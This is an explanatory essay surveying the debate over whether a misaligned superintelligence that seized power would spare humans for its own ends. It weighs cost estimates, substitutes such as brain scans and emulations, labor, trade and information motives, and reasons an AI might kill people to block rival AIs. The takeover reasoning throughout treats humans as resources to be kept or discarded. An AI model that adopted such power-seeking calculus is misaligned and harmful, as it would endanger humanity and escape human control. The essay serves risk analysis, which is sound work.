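# Why an AI that seized power might keep humans alive for its own purposes

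## Defining the claim to be judged

A superintelligence is an AI that is better than humans at essentially every cognitive task. People who study the risks of building one worry mainly about misalignment, in which the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and about takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power held by Earth-originating civilization. Some prominent researchers expect that nobody would survive a takeover. Others have suggested that even an AI with no affection for people might keep them alive, because it could learn from them, because other powerful agents might judge it by how it treated humans, or because it might later discover that killing them had been a mistake.

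### The default argument

Nate Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would kill everyone, even without malice. By burning the biosphere for energy, it could think faster and launch its space probes sooner, and so reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. (Soares recalled, without checking, that a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.) The sun offers far more energy than the Earth, but Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere as well, as long as it yields more energy than the AI needs to extract it. If the AI encloses the sun in solar collectors, the Earth freezes and people die even if the AI never attacks them directly.

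Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought a more ordinary cause mattered much more: an AI economy growing as fast as it can will wreck the climate and the rest of the human habitat as a byproduct. Soares's remaining reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build a second, rival one. He thinks killing these people is easier than policing them, but his critics dispute this.

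This argument assumes that the AI is indifferent to people, as Soares said several times, with some exasperation, in the discussion under his post. He was showing what an AI would do if it did not care about people at all, and he argues elsewhere that it will not care. One commenter pointed out that an AI that placed no value on people could still have reasons to keep them alive. It might have a use for them in trade or science, or be unsure how other powerful beings would respond to their deaths. Arguments that an AI would spare people for its own purposes all start from this possibility.

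### Instrumental and intrinsic motives

An agent has an instrumental motive for doing something when doing it serves another goal, and an intrinsic motive when the agent values it for itself. Soares's remarks about horses illustrate both. A carter in 1900 had an instrumental motive for keeping a horse, because it pulled the cart. Someone who keeps a horse today because she enjoys having it around has an intrinsic one. The horse population fell dramatically after the automobile removed the carter's reason, and the horses that remain are here largely because some people like them.

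An AI that keeps people in order to study how evolved minds behave is like the carter. An AI whose training happened to leave it with a slight wish that people not die is closer to the present-day owner, although an intrinsic motive need not be fondness. Another commenter on Soares's post imagined an AI that respects the boundaries of any creature with moral standing. It would leave humans alone because they already exist, would do the same for octopus people, and would have no urge to create humans if there were none.

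An AI that keeps people alive because a third party compensates it is still acting instrumentally, even if the third party is motivated by kindness. The compensation might come from aliens, or through acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

Evidence about one kind of motive is of little use in judging the other. Soares holds that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that survives its growth in capability, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. If he is right, intrinsic motives are unlikely. An AI could still have an instrumental motive, which requires no particular values, only a goal that living people would help it reach. The difficulty is showing that they would help.

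### Takeover, death and extinction

Discussions of AI risk often conflate takeover with extinction. One reader of the exchange between Soares and Christiano said they were confused about whether "P(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, meant the chance of an unaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of generally bad outcomes.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover and extinction precisely enough to work with. Redwood is an AI safety research group. Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power, other than by buying it from humans through deals the AIs then largely honor. The AIs must be acting egregiously against their developers' intentions, and no other group of humans may be controlling them. Takeover excludes worlds in which digital descendants of humanity, such as emulated minds,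 hold an appreciable share of the power. Extinction means that every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

An AI could take over while leaving most people alive, and even a failed attempt could kill a great many. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would end in extinction about a quarter of the time. He distinguishes deaths in the struggle for power, deaths caused by industrial expansion afterwards, and deaths inflicted by an AI that actively wants people dead or altered. These distinctions matter for judging motives because a weak reason to keep people alive could prevent the deaths from industrial expansion, when sparing people would take few resources. It would probably not restrain an AI that needs a pandemic to win. *Permanent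 Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly separates humanity's permanent loss of control from total extinction, a further risk that depends on the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

Greenblatt also uses "death" more broadly than its medical sense. If an AI rewires everyone's brain to make them approve of the AI, he counts those people as dead, because the change turns them into extremely different people without their informed consent. He also counts uploading someone, which means running a digital copy of their brain on a computer, as death unless the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection.

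A writer who argues that an AI would "preserve humanity" for the information may be describing what another writer means by extinction. Suppose an AI destroys every human brain by scanning it, then stores the scans without ever running them. On Greenblatt's definitions this looks like extinction, because no biological human is left and no emulation is running that anyone could accept or reject. A commenter who replied to Soares in 2023 used a looser rule, under which an AI that freezes everyone's brains and revives the people later has not killed them. If we extend that rule to scans, we can't say whether the AI has killed anyone until it either brings the people back or loses the files. Soares grants that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he still calls the event death, and he puts such possibilities among the "exotic afterlives" that a warning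 about lethal danger need not mention.

Stored scans therefore need a different name from living people. A record is stored information about people, such as genomes, archives or brain scans, that is not being run. An emulation, or upload, is a running copy of a person. Living preservation means keeping biological people alive. Survival means that extinction in Greenblatt's sense does not occur. Someone must still be living 300 years after the takeover, either in a biological body or as an emulation which that person would accept on reflection, so a record alone does not count.

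This is a low bar, and it gives odd results in some cases. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a looser standard for catastrophe, counting events that kill "all or almost all humans". If an AI kept, say, ten thousand people in a sealed habitat and let everybody else die, that would be omnicide by this standard but not extinction by Greenblatt's. An AI that let everyone live out a natural lifespan but prevented all births would seem to cause extinction on Greenblatt's definition, though the 2023 commenter expressly declined to call that killing. An AI that kept people for four centuries and then killed them would fall outside the 300-year window. A claim that "humanity survives" therefore means little unless it specifies how many people survive and for how long.

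### Who collected the arguments

The literature on why an AI might spare humans out of self-interest is scattered, and much of it is in forum posts and open letters. In 2012 Kaj Sotala was writing a survey of proposed responses to catastrophic AI risk and had found only two sources for the claim that AIs will need humans. He was certain he had heard it more often than that, so he asked for others on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. He wanted arguments that an AI which destroyed humanity would lose something essentially irreplaceable. He already had enough citations for the general argument that trade is more beneficial than conquest.

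The largest collection is Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), a letter to the AIs themselves. Turchin counted about 40 independent arguments in it and was still revising it in 2021. His guess is that an AI trying to improve itself will read whatever people have written about self-improving AI, so a text on the open internet will reach it no matter who builds it. He was writing mainly for what he calls a "Young AI", one that is above human level but not yet superintelligent. He considers this the most dangerous stage because such an AI still lacks understanding while it faces pressure from competitors and humans may try to switch it off.

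In his 2021 revision, Turchin concedes that many of his arguments are weak and says he gathers them in the hope that at least one will work. He describes the message as the last level of defense, for use if people have failed to prevent or slow the AI's creation, align it, catch it turning against them, and confine it. He puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%. He also asks the AI, if it must kill people, to do so reversibly by freezing their brains or at least storing scans of them, a case that the definitions classify differently.

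Turchin had predecessors, including Rolf Nelson, who publicly promised in 2007 that if people ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate rogue AIs and switch off those that destroyed humanity. He wanted any real rogue AI to have to wonder whether it was in the simulation. The same year, J. Storrs Hall opened a book with a letter urging future AIs to keep the consciences that people had given them. In 2023, James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller drew on Turchin for a shorter letter asking a superintelligence that neither loves nor hates people to spare them. They hoped that human readers would sharpen the arguments and spread copies into the training data of future AIs. *Epistle to the Successor* reworks their letter with the same aim and fewer human-centered assumptions, but concedes that the effort is probably quixotic. A rebuttal, *An Appeal to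 AI Superintelligence*, lists reasons for the AI not to preserve humanity. It accepts some of the letter's arguments as valid reasons to keep some humans, but not to keep anywhere near the present number.

When Turchin posted his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that Turchin would argue against extermination whether or not it was against the AI's interest, so his arguments were weak evidence at best. Turchin replied that some of them do not depend on his motives. If he offers an AI ten paperclips for his life, his wish to live is a reason to expect him to hand them over. The commenter was not persuaded, since someone making that offer might also bargain in bad faith. Turchin answered that one should analyze an argument before discounting it, and that a strong interest in a conclusion can help someone find good arguments for it. He added that a public pre-commitment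 such as Nelson's gives the AI a fact it could not have worked out alone.

Turchin is right about arguments whose steps the reader can check, because the writer's honesty doesn't matter there. But a promise is worth only as much as the promiser's power to keep it. The objection is also strong against the collection as a whole. Someone who wants to live gathered the forty reasons to spare people, so they don't show where the balance would lie after an equally thorough search for reasons against. A superintelligence could run both searches. It would probably find the good arguments without any letter, and Turchin says he would be content with that. We can therefore judge whether an AI would have these motives without settling the narrower question of whether a plea would move it.

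### Questions for any proposed motive

Five questions apply to each proposed motive. They work best in order, because if a motive fails an early question, the later ones may not matter.

1. What does sparing people cost the AI? The cost sets the level that a motive has to reach. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, in which case a very weak motive might be enough.

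2. Would a substitute do? Soares expects an AI to stop trading with a person at the point where it can rearrange the person's atoms into a better trading partner. A record or an emulation might serve the AI's purpose just as well as a living population, and for less.

3. How strong is the motive, compared with whatever else the AI could do with the same resources? In the comments on the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader noted that somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 does not give one percent of the pantry to apples. He just eats peaches. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant an actual willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of the AI's resources. That is the right thing to ask about, and a proposed motive has to supply a reason to expect it.

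4. How long does the motive last? *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, a 2026 restatement of the case for self-interested sparing, offers only a "conditional and temporary reprieve". A use for people can run out, as the carter's use for his horse did.

5. What treatment does the motive require? The same 2026 post allows that preservation could mean anything from a thriving humanity with meaningful autonomy to people kept alive in conditions they would not think worth living in. An AI that needs people only to exist has no reason, on that account, to give them anything more.

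## Comparing the cost of keeping people with the cost of substitutes

Christiano's estimate that keeping humans alive would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources rests mostly on a guess about time. In the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI that wants people to survive has to build up its industry a little more slowly, so that Earth stays livable. He guesses that this would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". The delay would be only hours or days on the views he associates with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but he finds those views implausible. Greenblatt of Redwood Research reasons the same way. He expects a delay of probably under a month and very likely under a year, and he puts the loss well below a billionth of the resources that AIs will ever reach. Neither shows how he converts the delay into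 a fraction of those resources.

### What a month's delay costs

By waiting, an AI loses the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach in the meantime. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light-years, a region holding about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of that region shrinks by roughly one light-year a year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the yearly loss is about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord gives as about one part in 5 billion. Space probes would be slower than light and so would reach less, but the proportion they lose each year is nearly the same at any speed above 2% of light's.

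The share lost is therefore the delay in years divided by 5 billion. A year's delay loses one part in 5 billion, and a month's loses one part in 60 billion. The AI would lose a trillionth by waiting a little under two days and a billionth by waiting five years. Christiano's range covers any delay between those last two, and his own guess of a month is near the middle of it on a logarithmic scale.

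The one-month figure is the weak point, because neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives it, and Christiano says it depends heavily on how AI development unfolds. But an error of a factor of ten would change little, since ten months would mean losing only one part in 6 billion. Ord's rate also assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. He warns that some evidence casts doubt on that model and that his limits may not hold if a very different one replaces it.

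Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, so a sixty-billionth, the share lost to a month's delay, would be about $1,700. The loss is less trivial in absolute terms, since Ord counts three galaxies lost every year, or a quarter of a galaxy a month. He thinks the proportion is what matters for most purposes, because a civilization would gain by waiting a year if that raised its chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, an AI that plans on this scale would gain by waiting a month for living people if they improved its prospects by more than one part in 60 billion and no substitute that used fewer resources would do the same.

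### Shares of sunlight and matter

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, a figure that comes up often in this debate. It is close to the yearly loss from delay, but only by coincidence. It is a share of one star's output, and Ord puts the number of stars within reach at a billion trillion or more. If an AI enclosed the Sun but left Earth its portion of the light, a project that needed the Sun's whole output for a year would take about a hundredth of a second longer.

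If the figure that Soares recalled is right, burning the entire biosphere would yield roughly as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun emits that much in less than half a millisecond, so the gain would be tiny for an AI that could capture much of the Sun's output, though large for one still confined to Earth.

Turchin instead estimates how much matter an AI would need to house everyone in space. The International Space Station weighs about 300 tons and supports six people, or 50 tons each, and he assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons each. Housing everyone would then take around 100 billion tons. Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and Turchin estimates that it makes up about half of the solid matter within easy reach in the inner Solar System, so the housing would take less than one part in 100 billion of that matter. He expects the energy, computing and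 time needed to build it to be small as well, though he doesn't estimate them. Turchin presents the result as an upper limit on what human atoms are worth to an AI, but he has calculated the matter needed to house people. Their bodies weigh about a billion tons by his count, a hundredth as much as the housing.

On the same figures, an AI that left Earth intact would give up about half the solid matter nearby. Greenblatt estimates that it would give up less than a billionth of everything it will ever reach. Both estimates can be right, because Turchin counts only the matter close at hand. An AI that plans for billions of years can ignore the loss of one planet if it already has the materials it needs, but not if it is short of building material this decade.

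### Why a small cost is not enough

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the argument that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He compared Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it; he would have to want to. Even if he spent $77 at a time on random things until his money ran out, he would be very unlikely to pay for any particular one.

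Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the essay criticized the Arnault example. One put Arnault's charitable giving at around $100 million, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another noted that people would be asking a superintelligence to leave them something they already have, which is easier to grant than a request for a gift. Yudkowsky could have picked a better example, but the criticism doesn't undermine his principle that an AI needing few resources to keep humans alive is no reason to think it has any motive to do so.

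He adds that if an AI did want people alive, even a small Solar System would be enough. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies run on 800 gigawatts. By Ord's figures, that is about four millionths of the sunlight falling on Earth (though growing food would take far more). Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that keeping people alive would take very few resources, and they mainly disagree about whether an AI would care. Christiano thinks that with so few resources at stake, even a tiny preference either way would decide the outcome. An AI that slightly preferred people dead would not be deterred by the resources needed to kill them.

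One commenter distinguished between caring a little about humans and caring enough to keep them alive. Suppose an AI would pay a dollar for your survival, in an economy that is rapidly taking the Earth apart. Air, food and shelter are no longer free, and a dollar won't buy your evacuation to a space habitat. This is a good objection to any motive of a fixed size. It has less force against the kind Greenblatt has in mind, where the AI will give up a billionth of whatever it owns, because that sum grows with the AI's wealth.

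### When sparing people is expensive

All the low estimates assume that the AI is patient, has no serious competitor and is already secure. If any of those assumptions fails, the cost can rise by many orders of magnitude.

Even slight impatience could make a weak motive insufficient to keep humans alive. Greenblatt says that slight motives would no longer suffice if the AI lost much more than one part in a million of everything it values by waiting a month. A discount rate of about a thousandth of a percent a year is enough to reach one part in a million. At 5% a year, a rate a human investor might use, the AI would lose about 0.4%, roughly 250 million times the loss from receding galaxies. An impatient AI would also care little about galaxies that take billions of years to reach, so nearby matter would count for more. Turchin warns that even a benevolent AI in a hurry might dismantle the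 Earth, although he notes that the planet's gravity makes asteroids easier to mine. Greenblatt says, however, that impatient AIs have less to gain from a takeover, since much of the value would have faded by the time they finished, and that they are more likely to accept a deal with humans instead.

Christiano thinks that war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Going a few days faster barely changes the total resources that AIs can ever reach, but it may let one AI seize a much larger share from the others. If a day's lead in such a war shifted 1% of everything from one AI to its rival, the slower AI would lose about 18 billion times as much from a day's delay as an AI with no rivals would. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, AIs will seldom be in the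 situation where sparing people means losing the most. Rival AIs would also lose less if they could agree to wait together, because a month's delay would take only one sixty-billionth of each one's share. But at least one of them would have to ask for the delay, and a commenter in the thread suggested that AIs dividing up the universe might leave humanity out of the negotiations.

A weak AI that is still fighting for control has more pressing reasons to kill people. Christiano expects that it might carry out threats to make humans back down, or struggle to be sure that living people were harmless. Turchin adds that human bodies are a convenient source of carbon for fuel and tiny machines, though this matters only while the AI has few other resources. But Turchin also argues that an attempt at mass killing would increase human resistance and make someone more likely to switch the AI off, and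 Greenblatt thinks that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a while. At this stage, sparing people could greatly hurt the AI's prospects or improve them, and we can't determine which from estimates based on cosmic resources.

Greenblatt also raises the possibility that an AI would never get around to keeping people alive. Human organizations are bad at pursuing very small, cheap aims unrelated to their main work, because somebody has to organize the effort. He considers this plausible but unlikely for an AI, and suspects that one already running an enormous industrial expansion would be better able to fit in a minor project.

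### The danger of a rival superintelligence

People might also harm the AI by building a rival superintelligence, as Soares warns. He argues that the AI would have reason to kill them because the alternatives are hard. It could protect everything it owns against whatever they came up with. Or it could watch them, but then it would have to catch every attempt while clever people did their best to hide from it.

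In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the need to stop competitors urgent, because the AI does not control the deadline, and they think it might drive a young AI to act before it is ready. An alliance of AIs would have the same need, since its members would not want to divide their shares again with a newcomer. The AI could permanently remove humanity's ability to build superintelligences, or it could become so strong that no later superintelligence could inconvenience it, though they doubt the second is possible if defending against some attacks always takes a lot of resources. An AI could remove humanity's ability without killing people, by confiscating the world's computer chips and keeping a close watch on everyone.

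Carl Shulman, a researcher who agreed almost entirely with Christiano in the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, replied that the watching would be cheap. An AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human, and they could double as the staff of the habitat and run its machinery. The cost would not be large beside the energy that human bodies use, let alone beside a trillionth of the AI's resources. Even if the police used ten times as much power as the people they guarded, the total would be about two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. (This multiple is an illustration. Shulman gives no wattage.)

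Shulman's reply is convincing if the AI already has superintelligent machines everywhere and only needs to make more of them. It does not apply to an AI that has yet to build them, so Soares's argument still stands for the early period.

Even excellent policing that takes few resources leaves some chance of failure, and a small chance of losing everything can outweigh the other drawbacks of keeping people alive. A one-in-a-billion chance of total loss is as bad, on average, as a delay of five years. The chance would have to fall below one in 60 billion before it mattered less than a month's delay. Christiano suggests that a moderately advanced civilization could get its chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity far below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Nobody in the debate defends a more exact figure. Risk may therefore be the largest drawback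 of keeping people alive, and an AI could avoid it by keeping something that can't build a rival, such as stored brain scans.

### What an AI could keep instead

An AI that wants something from humanity has several options for what to keep, and most of them take fewer resources than a living population. The table lists them roughly in order of the resources they need, from least to most. It includes estimates by mass and by share of cosmic resources because the sources use both.

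| What the AI keeps | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Archives and genomes | A few milligrams of advanced storage (Turchin) |
| Scans of every brain | About eight tons of the same storage, if each scan fills an exabyte (an illustration), plus the time it takes to scan everyone |
| Emulations of everyone | About a trillionth of cosmic resources, perhaps less (Greenblatt) |
| A small sheltered population | A space base of several thousand tons or less (Turchin) |
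| Everyone, in space habitats | About 100 billion tons (Turchin) |
| Everyone, on an intact Earth | Probably less than a billionth of cosmic resources (Greenblatt), or about half the easily available solid matter of the inner Solar System (from Turchin's figures) |

The order is reliable only when the options are compared for the same number of people. Keeping a few hundred people in a shelter might well take an AI fewer resources than scanning eight billion brains. The estimate for emulations also leaves less room than it seems to, because a trillionth of cosmic resources allows for less than two days of delay, and the AI would have to scan everyone it meant to run in that time.

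An AI that chooses well keeps living people only if the extra value they bring, compared with the best substitute, is greater than their extra cost:

*value of people − value of substitute > cost of people − cost of substitute*

When comparing people with substitutes, the AI would have to count the delay and upkeep that people involve and the risk that they cause trouble. The best substitute might be something non-human, such as an archive or a machine that the AI designs for the purpose.

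Suppose, to use invented numbers, that keeping people alive costs the AI a month's delay, or about 17 trillionths of its resources, and that emulations cost one trillionth. Suppose also that what it hopes to learn from humans is worth a billionth, about sixty times the cost of keeping them alive. The AI still does better with emulations if they could teach it 99% of what living people could, because living people then add only 10 trillionths of value for 16 trillionths of extra cost. If emulations could teach it only 98%, living people add 20 trillionths and the AI keeps them. But a one-in-100-billion chance that living people ruin everything for the AI adds another 10 trillionths to their cost, and the AI again does better with emulations.

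Turchin's estimate of what humans are worth to an AI compares keeping them with keeping nothing, so it leaves out substitutes. The benefits he counts include humans' practical uses and the bargains the AI would honor by letting them survive. He then subtracts the value of ending the danger they pose and the value of their atoms and habitat. He argues that the result will always be positive and suggests, without deriving the figure, that humans are worth at least 1% of the total value of everything available to the AI. Even if that figure were correct, an AI that stored everyone's brain scans and then killed the people might still get much of the benefit, including whatever it could later get by selling the scans to aliens.

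The same reasoning applies to choosing between ways of keeping people alive. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very slight motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while it kept them in a shelter. If the shelter serves the AI's purpose as well as an intact planet would, the AI would give up less by using the shelter.

### Labor and trade

The simplest use for people is work. Katja Grace's *We don't trade with ants* (2023) argues that humans would trade with ants if we could talk to them. It responds to those who dismiss trade between AIs and humans, often by saying that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops and look for leaks inside walls, and we can't force them to do this work.

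She also estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar, so she supposes that a colony would work for $5. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, which she estimates is about 70 grams of meat a day, and she guesses that less than that falls on the cafeteria floor. Light cleaning by humans costs about $35 an hour. She thinks ants miss out on this work because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, but an AI will be able to tell us.

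Grace has a good case about ants, but it depends on what the alternative costs. Hiring ants looks like a bargain because the alternative costs $35 an hour. If a robot could sweep the floor for a dollar a day, nobody would hire the ants, even if they could talk. Yudkowsky makes this point with a cookie. Arnault would pay $77 for one only if it was worth more than that to him and he couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could turn Earth's sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could make from the same light. He expects that a machine could do any human task using fewer resources.

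Soares similarly argues that humans keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to rearrange the matter in a cow into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, he expects that the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the automobile. An AI that can build a drone to do a person's job without wages no longer needs the person for that job, just as a carter who buys a truck no longer needs a horse to haul goods.

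The usual economic reply is Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person spends 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make the hamburgers, and the AI spends 10 joules instead of the 20 needed to make the video.

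Both sides gain from the trade, but the AI might still not bother with it. The trade saves the AI 10 joules, while the person uses 10,000, enough for the AI to make 500 videos itself. If the AI can take that energy, trading for a single video is a poor use of it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the more general point that the theory predicts mutual gains only under certain conditions, which fail when one side can force the other to work or take what it has. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that even where trade continues, the theory doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on.

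Maxwell Tabarrok is more hopeful in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. He argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialize, trade with them and become more productive, and are unlikely to be displaced as horses were. He grants that wages may not rise everywhere, and calls his case plausible and supported by history but not mathematically proven. So many readers asked about horses, which must also have had some comparative advantage over engines, that he addressed the question separately in *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025). His case relies partly on humans owning the AIs and spending the proceeds on things that other humans can make. A takeover would end that arrangement, so even if he is right about an ordinary economy, his argument offers little reassurance about one that humans no longer control.

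Grace concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, but she thinks they could become very powerful before then, in which case people might keep some niche uses for a while. She also says that a creature with no skills can be worth dealing with if it will move when asked, because that saves the trouble of killing it. We would gladly put out a plate of honey for ants that agreed to leave the house. Humans could likewise offer to move out of an AI's way, and the offer would be worth as much to the AI as the trouble it saved. A weak AI that feared resistance might give a lot in return, but an AI with the police force that Shulman describes could move people wherever it liked and would have almost no reason to give anything.

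## Testing the information motive

Information is a more plausible motive than labor for keeping humans alive. A superintelligence could build a machine that sweeps floors better than any human, but it can't learn facts about the world without evidence, and humans are evidence about several things that might matter to it. However, an AI can copy evidence, and once it has a good enough copy, it may no longer need the people.

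### What an AI gains by learning

Decision theorists measure how much an agent gains by finding something out before it acts. They call this the value of information:

*value of information = expected value of the best choice after learning − expected value of the best choice now*

To calculate the first term, the agent considers each finding it might make, predicts what it would then do and how good the result would be, and averages the values of those results, weighted by how likely it thinks each finding is.

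Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI expects to meet an alien civilization and sees a 10% chance that the aliens are hostile. Arming itself is worth 95 either way. Staying unarmed is worth 100 if the aliens are peaceful and 0 if they are hostile, which averages 90, so the AI arms itself. If it could learn for certain which kind of aliens it will meet by studying humans, it would arm only against hostile ones, and its expected outcome would rise to 99.5 (90% of 100 plus 10% of 95). The study is therefore worth 4.5. But if arming had no downside, and so was worth 100 in either case, the AI would arm whatever it learned and the study would be worthless. An AI that wants knowledge only as a means could therefore learn a great deal from people and still have no reason to keep them, because nothing it learned would change what it did.

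The gain from each extra person also shrinks quickly. Suppose the AI wants to know the smallest share of a bargain that humans will accept, on average, and that its losses grow with the square of its error. Suppose too that the variance among individuals is ten times the variance of the AI's first guess at the average. If errors are normally distributed, studying *n* people gives the AI *n*/(*n* + 10) of the value of knowing the average perfectly. Ten people give it half of that value, a thousand give it 99%, and the next billion together add less than 1%.

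Even so, diminishing returns don't rule out keeping everyone alive, because doing so takes so few resources. If everything the AI could learn from humans were worth a billionth of its resources, the knowledge left to gain after studying a thousand people would be worth less than the month's delay needed to keep Earth livable. The AI would then do better to study a thousand people in a shelter and let the rest die. If everything it could learn were worth two billionths, the remaining knowledge would justify the delay, provided that no emulation could supply it. These figures are illustrative, and nobody in the debate has offered a serious estimate of what the knowledge would be worth.

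The example also assumes that the AI wants to estimate an average. A sample of a thousand people would probably miss a trait that one person in a million has, though about 8,000 people alive today would have it. Studying a thousand people also cannot show how a stock-market crash or a world religion starts. An AI interested in rare traits or large societies would want many more people, or at least records of many more people.

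### Human minds and societies

An AI that is trying to take over has a reason to understand people, since it has to persuade, deceive or outmaneuver them. After it has won, few of its decisions depend on how humans behave unless it keeps some alive. Learning how to manage humans can't be its reason for keeping them, because it would need that knowledge only if it kept them.

If the AI did want to keep studying human psychology, an emulation would in most ways be a better subject than the person it was copied from. The AI could restart the emulation from the same state and change one thing at a time, whereas a living person would remember the last experiment. But a scan might have missed something important, so the AI would want to check its emulations against living people before relying on them. Once the emulations had passed those checks, it would have much less reason to keep the people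 alive.

Living people would be irreplaceable only if they had some ability that no copy shared. A participant in a 2012 LessWrong discussion joked about humans whose nonphysical souls can sense whether arithmetic statements are true. In the joke, machines keep these people in "truth farms", at least until they work out how to isolate the soul.

In a 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence, James D. Miller and three co-authors point out that the AI probably owes its existence in part to data that humans generated. They say most people would happily keep producing training data if the AI let them live in conditions at least as good as those of 2023.

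That offer would interest an AI that still learned from human writing and had no other source as good. It would be much less useful to the AI after a takeover. A superintelligence does nearly everything better than humans do, so it would learn few skills by imitating them, and it could learn about the physical world more directly with its own instruments. It could still learn how humans think from new human writing, but that would matter only if some decision depended on it, and emulations could produce the same kind of writing faster. The AI would also have no obvious need to meet the condition about living standards, because people in worse conditions can write too.

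Miller and his co-authors then ask the AI to let people live for a few more centuries so that they can build machines to search for ways humans could be valuable to it. The machines might well find something. But Soares expects that an AI would kill people because they can build powerful thinking machines, so the offer draws attention to the danger of keeping them alive as well as the benefit.

### Studying its own origins

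A commenter made a better argument in the 2012 discussion, which Kaj Sotala had started while gathering material for *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey he wrote with Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser. The commenter claimed that a broad range of superintelligences would preserve their history and study their origins intensely to help them work out what kinds of aliens they might meet.

The argument is meant to cover an AI whose only goal is to have as much gold as possible. Such an AI has no interest in humans, but it wants to keep its gold. After it has beaten every rival on Earth, the greatest remaining threat may come from another civilization. It knows of only one species that evolved intelligence and then built an AI. If it destroys the evidence of how that happened, it may never get it back. The commenter did not claim that every superintelligence would reason this way, "or even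 99% of those likely to be built", and admitted they were not overwhelmingly confident.

Gold is a good example because it shows that the argument doesn't require the AI to have any human values. But most of the evidence about the AI's origins exists outside living people. The evolution of intelligence left traces in fossils, genomes, and the bodies and behavior of other species. The development of AI left code, training records and a lot of correspondence. Living people also have memories of building it, including many details that nobody wrote down, but a good brain scan would capture most of those memories.

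When critics asked why the AI would bother, the commenter replied that history is valuable and irreplaceable. A long series of early wars might destroy it before the AIs had backed it up properly, though the commenter thought this unlikely. This gives an AI a reason not to destroy archives, and perhaps to scan everyone before it harms anyone. It is a weak reason to keep people alive afterwards, since a proper backup would already protect the history.

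Backing up humanity might be hard because the AI would have to know which details to save. Museums collected animal skins long before anyone could extract DNA from them, and a museum that had kept only drawings would have lost the DNA. A cautious AI might keep whole humans in case its scans had left out something it later wanted. Frozen bodies would serve this purpose about as well as living ones, though, and they might be better for studying history. A living population keeps changing, so the AI would learn less about the humans who built it from people born three centuries after a takeover than from a body preserved at the time.

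### Predicting aliens

Another participant in the discussion asked why an AI would learn more about aliens from human history than from several alternatives. It could study other AIs, which would exist anyway and could be far more diverse than humans. It could study animals, or design new forms of life to test a particular hypothesis, whereas human history is only the one scenario that happened to occur. It could also raise or simulate humans under many different conditions. And if AIs tend to replace the species that build them, other AIs are arguably better evidence than humans of what exists elsewhere in the universe.

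The original commenter answered that an AI studying only non-human life would miss some of the most interesting parts of its own story, and expected AIs to preserve much of Earth's ecosystem too. The commenter was also "mostly fine" with experiments that create living humans. This concession weakens the case that people would survive a takeover, because an AI content with humans raised from stored genomes need not spare anyone already alive.

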